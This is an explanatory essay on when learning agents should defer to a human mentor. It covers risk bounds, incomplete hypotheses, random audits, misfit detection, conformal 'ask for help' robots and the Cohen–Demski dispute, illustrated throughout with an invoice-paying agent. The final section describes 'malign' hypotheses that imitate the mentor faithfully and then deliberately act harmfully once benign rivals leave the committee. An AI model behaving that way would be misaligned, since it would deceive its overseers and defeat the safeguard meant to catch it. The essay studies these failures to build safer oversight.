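The 2025 paper extends the result to agents whose actions affect the situations they face later. In one of its examples, one action leads permanently to "Heaven" and another to "Hell", and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one. Many guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can always recover or that someone periodically resets it. Others compare the agent with a policy that starts from the situation the agent has reached, so an agent in Hell counts as successful if no action there would help.

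Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. After a single wrong action, the agent may lose all its later reward, up to one unit per step. If δ bounds the total added risk of such errors, the expected loss over T steps is at most about Tδ, so the total risk must go to zero, not just the average risk per decision. When δ shrinks as in the 2025 bound, the loss grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the average loss per step goes to zero.

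This result requires local generalization to apply to the consequences of actions. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the probabilities of what happens next must be close to those under the action the mentor would take in the current situation. The agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor would, and the mentor doesn't have to be optimal.

### Close by the chosen distance but not equally safe

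Suppose the distance between two invoices depends only on their amounts. The owner has paid a 200-euro invoice, and another for 200 euros arrives with a changed account number. The distance between the two invoices is zero, but paying the second would send the money to a fraudster. No value of L satisfies local generalization here, and the agent pays without asking.

Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case in medicine. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray usually carries about the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumped just above 3 mm, a distance based on size alone would still be small, despite the difference in risk. They reply that a better description of the two spots would place them far apart, and that the agent needs only a way to measure how far a new case is from earlier ones.

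Including the right feature may not be enough, because its scale also matters. Suppose the designer includes the account number in the distance, but changing it adds only 0.01, the same as a difference of 10 euros. With two numbers per invoice and 10,000 invoices, the algorithm sets ε at T^(−1/3), or about 0.046. Since 0.01 is below ε, the agent treats an invoice with a changed account number as familiar and may pay it. Local generalization now holds with L = 100, but Lε is 4.6, so the theorem gives no useful limit on the risk of even one mistake. ε would be small enough to make the agent ask only in a run planned for more than a million invoices.

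If the change counted for 1, the agent would be safe even if every policy in Π ignored account numbers. Those policies would keep proposing to pay, but the owner has never paid an invoice with a changed number, so the agent would have no similar case and would ask each time. The designer only has to know that a changed account number may matter, not what the owner does about it.

A designer who doesn't know which features matter could include many of them, but each one slows learning. If 30 numbers describe each situation, the agent must make 2⁶² times as many decisions to halve the share on which it asks the mentor. Plaut and colleagues also acknowledge that their algorithm needs perfect distances between situations. They compare this to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which is still a major open problem.

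Local generalization therefore weakens the need for realizability without removing it. The class must still contain the mentor for the total risk to vanish, but a good distance can protect against some errors that all policies in the class share. The designer now depends less on choosing the right class and more on choosing the right distance.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the mentor

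Imprecise probability represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, builds a theory of learning and decisions on such sets. It is meant for agents whose environment is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully.

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) calls a convex set of distributions over future observations an incomplete model. For example, if each observation is a number from 0 to 3, the model "the next number is odd" contains every distribution that puts all its probability on 1 and 3. An incomplete model is true if it contains the actual distribution, however complicated that distribution is, and several incomplete models can be true at once. Kosoy describes this setting as partially realizable.

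Suppose the owner never pays an invoice with a changed account number but otherwise decides in ways that no hypothesis captures. The agent considers three incomplete hypotheses about invoices she never pays:

- Account: those with a changed account number.
- Newcomer: those from suppliers she has used for less than a year.
- Amount: those above 500 euros.

For an invoice that a hypothesis covers, the hypothesis's set contains every distribution in which the probability of paying is zero. For all other invoices, the set contains every distribution. The agent uses a 700-euro spending limit as a rough guide to the owner's tastes, but asks her before paying anything that a remaining hypothesis forbids.

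The owner pays 300 euros to a new supplier, which rules out Newcomer, and later pays an invoice for 600 euros, which rules out Amount. None of her answers can rule out Account. From then on, the agent asks only about invoices with changed account numbers, and it never pays one on its own. This agent would ask one question about every ten months in the earlier case, where matching the best spending limit meant paying a fraudster about that often.

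The agent still makes mistakes about her tastes, such as paying an invoice she would have held because of her mood, but these mistakes don't affect the prohibition. By contrast, a full hypothesis that combined the prohibition with a 700-euro limit would be ruled out the first time she held an ordinary 300-euro invoice, and the agent would lose the prohibition too.

Her answers can rule out prohibitions but never confirm them. If she pays an invoice, the agent can rule out every hypothesis that forbids paying it, so in this example she can give that answer at most twice before only Account is left. If she holds the invoice, the agent can rule out nothing, because she may have held it as a matter of taste. The agent therefore has to keep asking or hold such invoices without asking.

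*Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) studies hypotheses that give each input a set of acceptable answers. It distinguishes learners that see the whole set from those that see a single answer and may or may not be told whether their own answer was a mistake. A mentor who only shows what she would do reveals one acceptable action but not the others she would have accepted.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) lets a learner list several possible answers. The list counts as a mistake if it contains no correct answer or includes one that the true hypothesis rules out. Apart from logarithmic factors, the lowest achievable number of mistakes in N rounds is constant or proportional to either √N or N, depending on the hypothesis class. For the hardest classes, a learner can therefore keep making mistakes at a nearly constant rate even though the class contains a true hypothesis.

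### Giving an incomplete hypothesis a posterior weight

Bayes' rule needs a probability for every answer, but an incomplete hypothesis often doesn't provide one. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) fills in the missing probabilities with the predictor's own forecasts. The same idea can be applied to the imitator with a finite class. For invoices with a changed account number, the Account hypothesis predicts that the owner will hold. For all other invoices, it uses the weighted average of the predictions from hypotheses that do make one.

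The hypothesis's weight then stays the same after every answer about an ordinary invoice, because it predicted that answer exactly as well as the average. When the owner holds an invoice with a changed account number, the hypothesis's weight rises. If the weight starts at 0.01 and the other hypotheses put the probability of holding at 0.1, it reaches 0.91 after three such answers.

If the prohibition is true, Account's weight never falls, so Account stays in the top set forever if its weight starts above α. Theorem 2 of Cohen and colleagues guarantees this for a full hypothesis only with high probability. While Account is in the top set, the imitator never pays an invoice with a changed account number on its own. On ordinary invoices, the imitator can leave Account out of the comparison, so the prohibition doesn't cause extra questions.

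An agent that acted on the average forecast would be less safe. In this example, it would make about 2.2 forbidden payments in expectation before it had fully learned the rule, even if it saw the owner's answer each time. Taking the lowest probability in the top set avoids those payments.

Kusum's own result is about predicting endless sequences of zeros and ones. It uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that programs can query about the behaviour of other programs using the same device. The class can therefore include hypotheses that refer to the predictor's own forecasts. Suppose an incomplete model puts computable upper and lower bounds on the probability of each next bit. If the process generating the bits satisfies these bounds, the predictions approach the range between them with probability 1, even if nothing in the class describes the rest of the process.

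This improves on ordinary Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian method that considers every computable hypothesis. Kusum credits Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane with showing that the ordinary method can fail to learn even that every second bit repeats the one before, although a normalised version learns such patterns. Kosoy had already proved in a 2017 paper that, for any countable list of incomplete models, some forecaster converges to every true one. The method treats forecasts as prices in a betting market and sets them so that the bettors together can't make a profit. If the forecasts kept violating a true model, a bettor who knew that model could profit from them.

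### Guarantees for the worst case

When a hypothesis allows a set of distributions, the agent can judge each action by its worst-case reward, which *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* defines as the action's lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set. The value of the hypothesis is the highest worst-case reward that any action offers. If the hypothesis is true, an agent that learns successfully earns an average reward close to this value or higher. The environment may use a different distribution from the set at every step, even in response to what the agent has done.

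Suppose the class contains only one true model, in which phoning the supplier before paying always gives an expected reward of at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and paying at once could lead to anything. The agent is then guaranteed an average reward of about 0.9. If paying at once would in fact always earn 0.95, the agent is guaranteed that much only if the class contains another true model that includes this fact. A model that allows every outcome is always true but gives no useful guarantee.

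Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, analyses agents that repeatedly choose among actions whose outcomes have this kind of uncertainty. For classes loosely similar to linear models, the total shortfall from the guaranteed value grows roughly with √T. Appel and Kosoy's paper on robust decisions improves the bound. It also covers tasks that run in separate episodes, where the shortfall grows like

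H · √(S³AT)

apart from logarithms, for T episodes with H steps each, S states and A actions. The previous bound for this problem grew with T^(2/3). Appel and Kosoy also show which classes allow the shortfall to grow more slowly than T by at least some fixed power. But their algorithm for episodic tasks isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve a shortfall that grows with √T.

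These theorems limit only average losses. A shortfall of √T over 10,000 decisions could include 100 decisions on which the agent lost the entire reward. The episodic result also assumes that each episode starts fresh, while Plaut and colleagues' 2025 result covers harm that lasts for the rest of the run.

Using incomplete hypotheses weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it, because the hypothesis that forbids the disaster must still be true. If the owner once pays an invoice with a changed account number because the supplier told her about the change in person, that refutes the Account hypothesis. The designer could widen the hypothesis to allow a 1% probability of paying, which might keep it true. But like an additive match, the widened hypothesis would no longer stop the imitator from sometimes paying without asking.

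This approach also depends partly on the choice of sets, because a set can rule out payments only by the features used to define it. The agent could ask the mentor whenever its remaining hypotheses allow a disastrous action, but with hypotheses that vague, it would have to ask about almost every invoice.

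## Detecting that no hypothesis fits the mentor

An agent that asks its mentor only when its committee disagrees can't find an error that the whole committee shares. It also needs answers from cases where the committee agrees, which it can get by asking at random or when the mentor steps in unasked. It then needs a rule for deciding when the mentor's answers fit none of its hypotheses.

### Random audits

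In a random audit, the agent asks the mentor even though the committee is unanimous, with a small fixed probability r that doesn't depend on the input. If the mentor always answers the same case in the same way, a single audit can expose misspecification, because her answer may contradict every remaining hypothesis.

Clean audits, in which her answer matches the committee's, limit how often the agent errs alone. If a share p of its unanimous decisions is wrong, the probability that n audits all come back clean is

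(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

At p = 3/n, this is e⁻³, or about 5%. A higher error rate would make a clean record even less likely, so after n clean audits the designer can be 95% confident that

p ≤ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. It warns against assuming that a technique is safe just because nothing has gone wrong in a limited number of operations.

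The limit is 1% after 300 clean audits and 0.1% after 3,000. Lowering it to one in a million requires about three million clean audits, which would take 25,000 years at a firm that handles 1,000 invoices a month and audits 1% of them.

The limit is a worst case. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such cautious bounds as estimates in later calculations may backfire, and they recommend a prior that uses all the available information. Suppose a wrong payment costs 200 euros and a question costs two. After 300 clean audits, treating the 1% limit as the real error rate gives an expected loss of two euros per invoice, the same as the cost of a question, so the agent might as well ask about every invoice. A prior under which all error rates are equally likely gives an expected rate of 0.33%, and another common uninformative prior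 gives half that. If the owner knows that fraudsters send about one invoice in 10,000, her own estimate may be far lower, and 300 clean audits will hardly change it.

The audit rate also determines how much damage a shared error does before anyone notices. The agent audits each invoice it would get wrong with probability r, so on average it makes

(1 − r)/r

silent errors before the first audit that reveals one. At r = 1%, this is 99, however rare the error is. If a fraudulent invoice arrives every ten months, the discovery takes about 83 years.

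The designer can audit expensive decisions more often. If each error costs v and she wants to lose no more than B on average before the discovery, the audit rate r must be at least v/(v + B). If B is 2,000 euros, she must audit 9% of 200-euro invoices and 96% of 50,000-euro ones. As v grows without limit, r approaches 1, and the agent has to ask every time. Because auditing lets some errors happen, it doesn't help if the first one is irreparable.

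The 3/n limit holds only if future invoices resemble the audited ones. If no fraudster has targeted the firm yet, a clean audit record is no evidence of how the agent will handle fraud. Even if future invoices do resemble the audited ones, the limit applies only to the average error rate across all invoices. If one invoice in 10,000 has a changed account number, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 random audits include none of these, and the agent could be wrong about every such invoice.

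### Answers that every hypothesis found improbable

When a mentor's answers are partly random, one surprising answer is only weak evidence that no hypothesis fits. Posterior weights don't reveal the misfit either, because they only compare hypotheses within the class. They still sum to one in the earlier example, where three hypotheses put the probability of payment at 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 for invoices the owner always holds. To detect the misfit, the agent needs a standard of comparison from outside the class.

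It can get one by adapting the betting argument behind Theorem 2. The designer picks an alternative set of predictions g, such as 0.5 for each answer. For every hypothesis h, the agent tracks the ratio

(probability g gave to all the answers so far) / (probability h gave to them)

If h is exactly right about the mentor, this ratio has an expected value of 1 after any number of answers, and the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. The agent raises an alarm once the ratio has passed 1,000 for every hypothesis in the class. In a realizable class, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most one in 1,000, however many questions the agent asks.

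Each time the owner holds one of these invoices, the ratio for the 0.90 hypothesis rises fivefold, and the ratios for the other two rise faster. The alarm therefore sounds at the fifth answer. By then the agent has paid about 110 such invoices on average, because it asks about only 4% of them. An added audit rate of 10% reduces that number to about 30.

The alternative must predict the mentor better than every hypothesis does, even if it is wrong about her. A coin toss usually won't. Suppose the owner also sends back answers about ordinary invoices, of which she pays 90%, just as the best hypothesis predicts. The coin toss predicts those answers worse, and this loss outweighs its gain on the invoices she always holds unless they make up nearly a fifth of her answers. To detect an exception that affects one invoice in 10,000, the designer would need an alternative that differs from the hypotheses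 only on such invoices, so the designer would already have to suspect the exception.

A posterior predictive check, which *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) describes as the most common way to look for flaws in a Bayesian model, has no explicit alternative. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (2026) traces such measures of surprise to work by Guttman, Box, Rubin and others from 1967 onward. The check has three steps:

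1. Draw hypotheses from the posterior, and have each one generate an artificial set of answers.
2. Calculate some summary of each artificial set, and the same summary of the real answers.
3. Count how often the artificial summaries are at least as extreme as the real one. If they almost never are, the model fits badly.

Whether a check detects the misfit depends on which summary of the mentor's answers it uses. The owner whose moods each last for ten invoices pays all ten or none, with equal probability. A model that treats her answers as independent coin tosses reproduces the share of invoices she pays, so checking that share would not reveal the misfit. But over 1,000 invoices the model would switch between paying and holding about 500 times, while she would switch about 50 times, so checking the number of switches would easily reject the model.

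The share of changed account numbers that she holds would be just as revealing. But a designer who thought to check it could have included the account number in the hypothesis class from the start. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* describes having to design a summary for each feared kind of misfit as a fundamental difficulty of the method.

An ordinary check also uses the same answers twice, once to form the posterior and once to test it, which makes a bad model look better than it is. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) notes that checks against separate data have reliable error rates under standard conditions, and an agent could set aside some audit answers for this purpose. However, *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) points out that passing a check isn't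 enough to validate a model, and that a failure may come from an error in calculating the posterior instead of a faulty hypothesis class.

### A robot arm that measures its own confusion

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built a test of fit into a robot arm that learns from people how to carry a cup. In the demonstration experiments, the robot had 19 hypotheses. Each gave different weights to moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. Together, the weights determine a cost for every path, and the robot assumes that a person picks a path with a probability proportional to

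e^(−β × cost)

Here β, the robot's "situational confidence", measures how closely a person's choices follow the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis gives one path a penalty of 1 and another a penalty of 2. At β = 3, the person would take the first path 95% of the time, and at β = 0 she would choose at random. If she takes the second path, β = 0 fits her choice best.

Most earlier methods fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues' robot infers it together with the hypothesis, using nine values from 0.01 to 100. If the most probable β is below a set threshold for every hypothesis, no hypothesis explains the person's behaviour. The robot can then stop and ask, whereas another learner might treat the misfit as noise.

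Twelve people guided the arm through several tasks. When they kept the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right hypothesis. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a preference that no hypothesis covered, the robot had low confidence in every hypothesis.

This result changed when the person started in a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that the person cared about the laptop. The laptop did not affect other people's paths, and including those paths lowered the robot's confidence. An agent can miss its own misspecification in the same way if all the invoices with changed account numbers also happen to be large.

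The opposite mistake occurred when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The optimal path drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy even though the hypothesis class contained the right objective, and the robot identified that objective clearly only after combining all 12 demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing hypothesis from a wrong assumption about how people choose.

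In a later study, 12 participants corrected the moving arm by pushing it. On half of the tasks, the robot had no hypothesis about the feature they were correcting, which was either the angle of the cup or its height above the table. On those tasks, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one with a fixed β, and participants reported less unintended learning. It did better because it learned little from pushes it couldn't explain, so it still didn't learn what the person wanted. On the other tasks, the difference between the robots was not significant.

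An agent gets evidence from these pushes only if someone is watching. The owner of the firm can't correct a payment she hasn't noticed. Bobu and colleagues also expect the test to weaken as hypothesis classes become richer, since some hypothesis will then explain almost any single input. Only a large and varied set of inputs could rule out every hypothesis.

### Calibrating when to ask

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It doesn't test whether any hypothesis is right, but uses a sample of the mentor's answers to set a threshold for asking, whatever the quality of the model. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Their method, KnowNo, works as follows:

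1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.
2. Beforehand, a person labels the correct option in 400 example scenarios. Each scenario gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option.
3. To be right at least 85% of the time, the robot takes the 341st lowest of these 400 scores as its threshold q.
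4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If only one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

The guarantee is that

P(the correct option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the permitted error rate, here 15%. The proof needs only that the scenarios are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable. The score of the new scenario is then equally likely to take any of the 401 places in a ranking with the other 400. It is among the lowest 341 with probability 341/401, just over 85%, and in that case the robot keeps the correct option.

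The proof does not assume realizability, because a bad model only makes the robot ask more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options, the method still met its target on a kitchen task, but the robot had to ask in 86% of scenarios instead of 67%.

Ren and colleagues tested one alternative that worked like a committee. It asked the language model the same question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt, and counted the answers. In some scenarios, the model never chose the correct option. Requiring broader agreement couldn't help there, because the attempts didn't disagree.

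The 85% is an average over both calibration sets and scenarios. To be 99% sure that one particular calibration set of 400 gives at least 85%, Ren and colleagues adjust the threshold. Under the formula they use, this means calibrating for about 89%.

The theorem's guarantee is also an average over the decisions on which the robot asks and those on which it acts alone. On the kitchen task, the robot acted alone in about a third of scenarios. The theorem allows errors in up to 15% of all scenarios, and if they all fell in that third, almost half of the robot's unaided actions would be wrong.

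Average coverage gives almost no protection on rare inputs. If one invoice in 10,000 has a changed account number, an agent that gets every one of them wrong loses only 0.01 percentage points of coverage. To rule that out, ε must be below one in 10,000, and the calculation in step 3 then needs at least 10,000 labelled invoices. With fewer, the required score is past the end of the list, so the agent keeps every option and always asks.

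A designer who knows which inputs matter can calibrate separately for them. Calibrating to a 5% error rate among changed account numbers would take at least 19 labelled examples, which arrive in about 190,000 invoices. This can't be done for every possible kind of input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that no method can give an exact guarantee for each individual case without assumptions about the distribution. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) adds that if features vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee would have to return trivial sets of options, so an agent using it would always have to ask the mentor.

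Exchangeability fails when fraudsters change their methods, and also when the agent's own actions affect what it sees next. Ren and colleagues handle the second problem by calibrating on whole sequences of steps, using the lowest probability the model gave to a correct step in each sequence. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends the method to mentors whose behaviour changes. The extended method keeps recalibrating from whatever answers it receives, and asks for more when it detects a change. Its coverage guarantee is asymptotic, so it does not apply to errors made before the agent adapts.

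More recent work also changes how the robot responds to uncertainty. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks, describes a variant of KnowNo that accounts for the risk of the chosen action. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) gives "none of the above" a larger role. The robot samples ten possible actions and predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model chooses among descriptions of these outcomes or rejects them all. If several options remain after calibration, the robot asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide the arm.

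All ten sampled actions may share an error. Yuan and colleagues describe a user who asks for a block to be put in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and every sampled action puts it in the right-hand hole. A model that sees only those options tends to choose that hole. Yuan and colleagues' method first has the model list what the user might mean. This raises the possibility that the user is left-handed and shifts some probability to "none of the above".

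In 20 trials with ambiguous instructions about where to put a cup, the calibrated robot took a wrong action in 10%, compared with 40% for an uncalibrated one. A person had to guide the calibrated robot's arm for 6% of the steps on this task, compared with 16% under EnsembleDAgger, which asks for help when a committee of policies disagrees. EnsembleDAgger needed more help because its policies often disagreed about movements that would all have worked. The guarantee assumes that the robot predicts and describes the outcomes correctly, so an error in its predictions or descriptions can still go unnoticed.

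### A hypothesis for "none of these"

A catch-all hypothesis, the claim that none of the others is true, would add the same option to the hypothesis class, but statisticians have long objected that it makes no predictions. In a discussion reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (2015), a post on the blog Error Statistics, Barnard insists that hypotheses must be defined well enough to calculate probabilities for the data. Lindley replies that a posterior is always conditional on the hypotheses suggested so far, and that anyone with a new one can add it later.

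For an imitator, the catch-all can be safe but impractical. Suppose it assigns no probability to any action, since anything might be true. While it is in the top set, the lowest probability for every action is zero, so the imitator always asks the mentor and saves the mentor no work.

Suppose instead that the catch-all gives paying and holding a probability of 0.5 each. It starts with half the weight, and the other half belongs to a hypothesis that puts the probability of paying an ordinary invoice at 0.98. The imitator now asks the owner about 48% of invoices, and each time the owner pays one, the odds against the catch-all almost double. Because the catch-all makes predictions, it can be wrong like any other hypothesis, and with α at one in a million it drops out after 21 such answers, or about 44 invoices. When the first changed account number arrives months later, the catch-all can no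 longer trigger a question.

Such a hypothesis is more useful as the alternative in the betting test, where it never affects the agent's actions and only has to show that the others predict badly.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, use a catch-all to reserve room for hypotheses nobody has proposed yet. It stands for a set of possible predictions. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, it takes its weight from the catch-all, and the old hypotheses keep their weights relative to one another. The catch-all provides a way to add a hypothesis but doesn't indicate when one is needed.

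### After the alarm

Once an agent has good evidence that no hypothesis fits, its posterior weights and its committee's agreement no longer justify acting alone. The safe response is to go back to asking about every decision, including kinds where it has found no error, until someone identifies the cause. The agent can't infer from one contradicted audit whether the owner objected to the account number, the supplier or the date. The owner should also review earlier payments, since some may still be recoverable.

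In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021), a robot that helps a person steer does something similar. When none of the goals it knows explains her input, it gives back control, watches her finish the task, and adds the new goal to the ones it knows. Bobu and colleagues also mention the option of disregarding inputs that no hypothesis explains and continuing with the task. An agent that defers to a mentor would then discard the evidence it most needs.

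Finding the missing hypothesis is harder than detecting that one is missing. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a failed posterior predictive check gives limited guidance on how to build a better model. The agent can ask the mentor for an explanation as well as an answer. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) built a robot that identifies which features people's demonstrations have covered too thinly, says so in plain language, and requests demonstrations of those features. It recovered people's objectives significantly better than a robot that asked at random. An owner who phones her suppliers about changed account numbers could explain her rule in one sentence, but the agent could use the explanation only if it can represent the rule.

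A new hypothesis needs a fair starting weight. Someone who invents it after seeing the answers can make it fit all of them, so a perfect fit to old data shouldn't raise that weight. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method can fail to converge on the truth even after someone has proposed the true hypothesis, because people can endlessly propose false hypotheses fitted to past data. The paper instead treats each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the old answers exactly as well as the agent did.

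This also restores the imitator's protection. If the new hypothesis is exactly right and enters with weight w, the proof of Theorem 2 applies from that point on, and the hypothesis stays in the top set with probability at least 1 − α/w.

Earlier calibration no longer applies, because the new hypothesis changes when the agent acts and when it asks. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate their robot after each round of retraining for this reason. The count of clean audits must also restart at zero.

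## The dispute over whether realizability can hold for a human mentor

These tests and repairs would matter less if some hypothesis could match a human mentor exactly. Two alignment researchers, Michael Cohen and Abram Demski, disagreed in 2021 about whether one could. Cohen announced the imitator that February in an online post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. In May, Demski listed five objections to designs of this kind in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, and the two debated them in the comments.

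In the worst case, a very rich class contains hypotheses that predict the mentor well for a long time and then deliberately predict something harmful. Cohen and Demski call such hypotheses malign and the others benign. The committee stops a malign hypothesis only if a benign one remains on the committee and disagrees with it.

### Modelling the mentor instead of the world

An agent that models the whole world has to model the computer it runs on, so a true hypothesis would have to describe the agent itself. Cohen argued that imitation avoids this problem because an imitator models only a person and "can just be bigger than the demonstrator".

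Demski replied that this amounts to placing the computer outside the universe, and asked whether Cohen was assuming that the computer has no influence on the person. Cohen answered that his theory covers mentors who don't depend on how the computer operates. He thought that in practice the computer would rarely be among the main causes of what a person does. He said he had worked in a setting that lacks the realizability problem rather than solved it.

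Cohen's premise allows the agent to influence the mentor in ordinary ways. If the owner of the small firm becomes stricter after the agent pays several large invoices, a hypothesis can take those payments into account. The difficulty arises if she looks up the agent's posterior weights before deciding, because an exact hypothesis about her would then have to calculate the weights of every hypothesis, including its own.

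### In the class and on the committee

Demski objects that the proof requires a good hypothesis to be among the top 100, or however many the committee holds, and not merely in the class. If it ever drops out of the committee through bad luck, the malign hypotheses can all give the same wrong answer. He considers the requirement unrealistic because no feasible hypothesis captures everything about a person. Even if his own behaviour were fully deterministic and his brain had only 100 neurons with ten settings each, an exact copy would be one of 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities.

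Cohen pointed out that his bound on bad luck, Theorem 2, covers all moments at once, so the risk doesn't build up over a long run. Demski accepted that realizability has this effect. They agreed that the open question was what happens without realizability.

But even when the class contains the truth, the bound can be very large. With 10¹⁰⁰ equally weighted hypotheses, the limit on questions in Theorem 1 rises to at least 10⁴⁰⁰. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* thought that the true hypothesis about a human probably has a weight below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

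Cohen replied that most rivals would drop out quickly, because at least half of them would fail to predict a given paragraph. As long as this continues, the number of answers needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the true hypothesis's prior weight. With the commenter's figure, the agent would still need 10¹⁴ bits of evidence, or 100 billion paragraphs from the mentor if each supplied 1,000 bits.

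Once the poor predictors are gone, the number of questions depends on how much weight the malign hypotheses have compared with the true one. The commenter feared that the true hypothesis might take 100 more bits to specify than a malign one, which could mean about 2¹⁰⁰ questions. Cohen expected the true one to be simpler, since a malign hypothesis has to compute both what the mentor would do and when to depart from it. The commenter objected that a short program can generate a longer one and run it, so a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole.

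### Sally, flowers and butter

In Demski's main example, Sally has opinions about flowers, butter, salt and many other things, and none of these opinions helps to predict the others. After a while, the top 100 hypotheses all predict her well in ordinary situations, but each has made a lucky guess about a different topic. A benign hypothesis, Ted, is right about flowers, and a malign one, Jerry, is right about butter.

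Butter then unexpectedly becomes a major part of Sally's life. Ted predicts her badly, loses probability weight and falls out of the top 100. The remaining hypotheses are all malign, so they can agree on something harmful. If flowers had come up instead, Ted would have stayed in the top 100.

This can happen quickly. Suppose Ted and Jerry start with equal weights, and each gives Sally's actual choices a probability of 0.9 on the topic it predicts well and 0.5 on the other. Every answer about butter multiplies the odds in Jerry's favour by 1.8. With α at 0.01 and only these two hypotheses, Ted leaves the committee after eight answers. Later answers about flowers would restore Ted's weight, but an imitator with only Jerry on its committee never asks for them.

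If the class contains a true hypothesis, such losses are bounded. Demski argued that otherwise hypotheses can keep overtaking each other forever, as in the random walk between the two coins, and the best benign hypothesis can fall below any given rank.

### Whether benign hypotheses lose more than malign ones

Cohen replied that nothing in the example makes malign hypotheses better informed than benign ones. A class that contains a malign hypothesis about butter should contain a benign one too, so only their relative weights matter. Demski said this was a new way of thinking for him and asked Cohen to spell it out, but the thread ended before Cohen did so.

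The argument can work without a hypothesis that exactly matches the mentor. Suppose every malign hypothesis has a benign twin that starts with a tenth of the malign one's weight and makes the same predictions until the malign one errs. Until then, every answer changes both weights by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. If the twin is in the top set when the malign hypothesis errs, the imitator can't give the harmful action a higher probability than the twin does.

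Whether the committee includes the twins then depends on how the agent picks it. If 100 equally weighted malign hypotheses and their twins make up the whole class, each twin has a weight of about 0.0009. A committee of the 100 heaviest hypotheses would exclude every twin, while a top set with α = 0.0005 would include them all.

Cohen's argument requires a search thorough enough to find both twins. He acknowledged that a less exhaustive search might find the malign version of a hypothesis and miss the benign one, and that he had no method that reliably finds both. The twins also protect only against deliberate errors. If neither twin captures the owner's distrust of changed account numbers, both predict that she would pay the fraudster.

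Another commenter on Cohen's post proposed a rule that uses the weights directly, for a mentor who always chooses the same one of two actions in the same case. The rule assumes that the starting weights of malign hypotheses total at most ε. For each action, the agent adds up the starting weights of the remaining hypotheses that predict it. If one action leads by more than ε, the agent takes it, because that action would also lead among the benign hypotheses alone. The agent also acts if all the remaining hypotheses predict the same action, and otherwise it asks the mentor.

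If every hypothesis starts with a weight of at least δ, the number of questions is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε at 1% and δ at 0.1%, this is about 17, ignoring constant factors, whereas the enumeration algorithm may need 999 questions for 1,000 hypotheses. Acting on a clear lead requires the benign hypotheses to be safe as a group, but none of them has to be exactly right. Acting on unanimity still requires the true hypothesis, because once the remaining weight has fallen to ε or less, every hypothesis left could be malign.

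### The best hypothesis at the end of a finite life

Cohen said that there would be one best realistic hypothesis, and Demski answered that this was the realizability assumption itself. Cohen replied that he meant over a finite lifetime. He argued that some hypothesis must be best at the end, and that its weight can never have come too close to zero, because it could not have recovered from that. A small enough α would therefore have kept it on the committee throughout.

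Such an α always exists, but the designer has to choose it in advance. If 1,000 answers about butter come first and 1,001 about flowers follow, Ted ends up ahead of Jerry. But after the butter answers, Ted's weight is about 10⁻²⁵⁵, so α would have to be at least that small. With both hypotheses on the committee, the imitator would ask the mentor about 40% of its decisions on either topic, so questions would not become rare.

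Cohen also doubted that a fixed list of hypotheses was a good model of a capable learner, which can invent new ones. If one hypothesis explains Sally's attitude to flowers and another her attitude to butter, the learner can easily combine them. The combination would predict her better than either alone, and evidence about neither topic could remove it from the committee.

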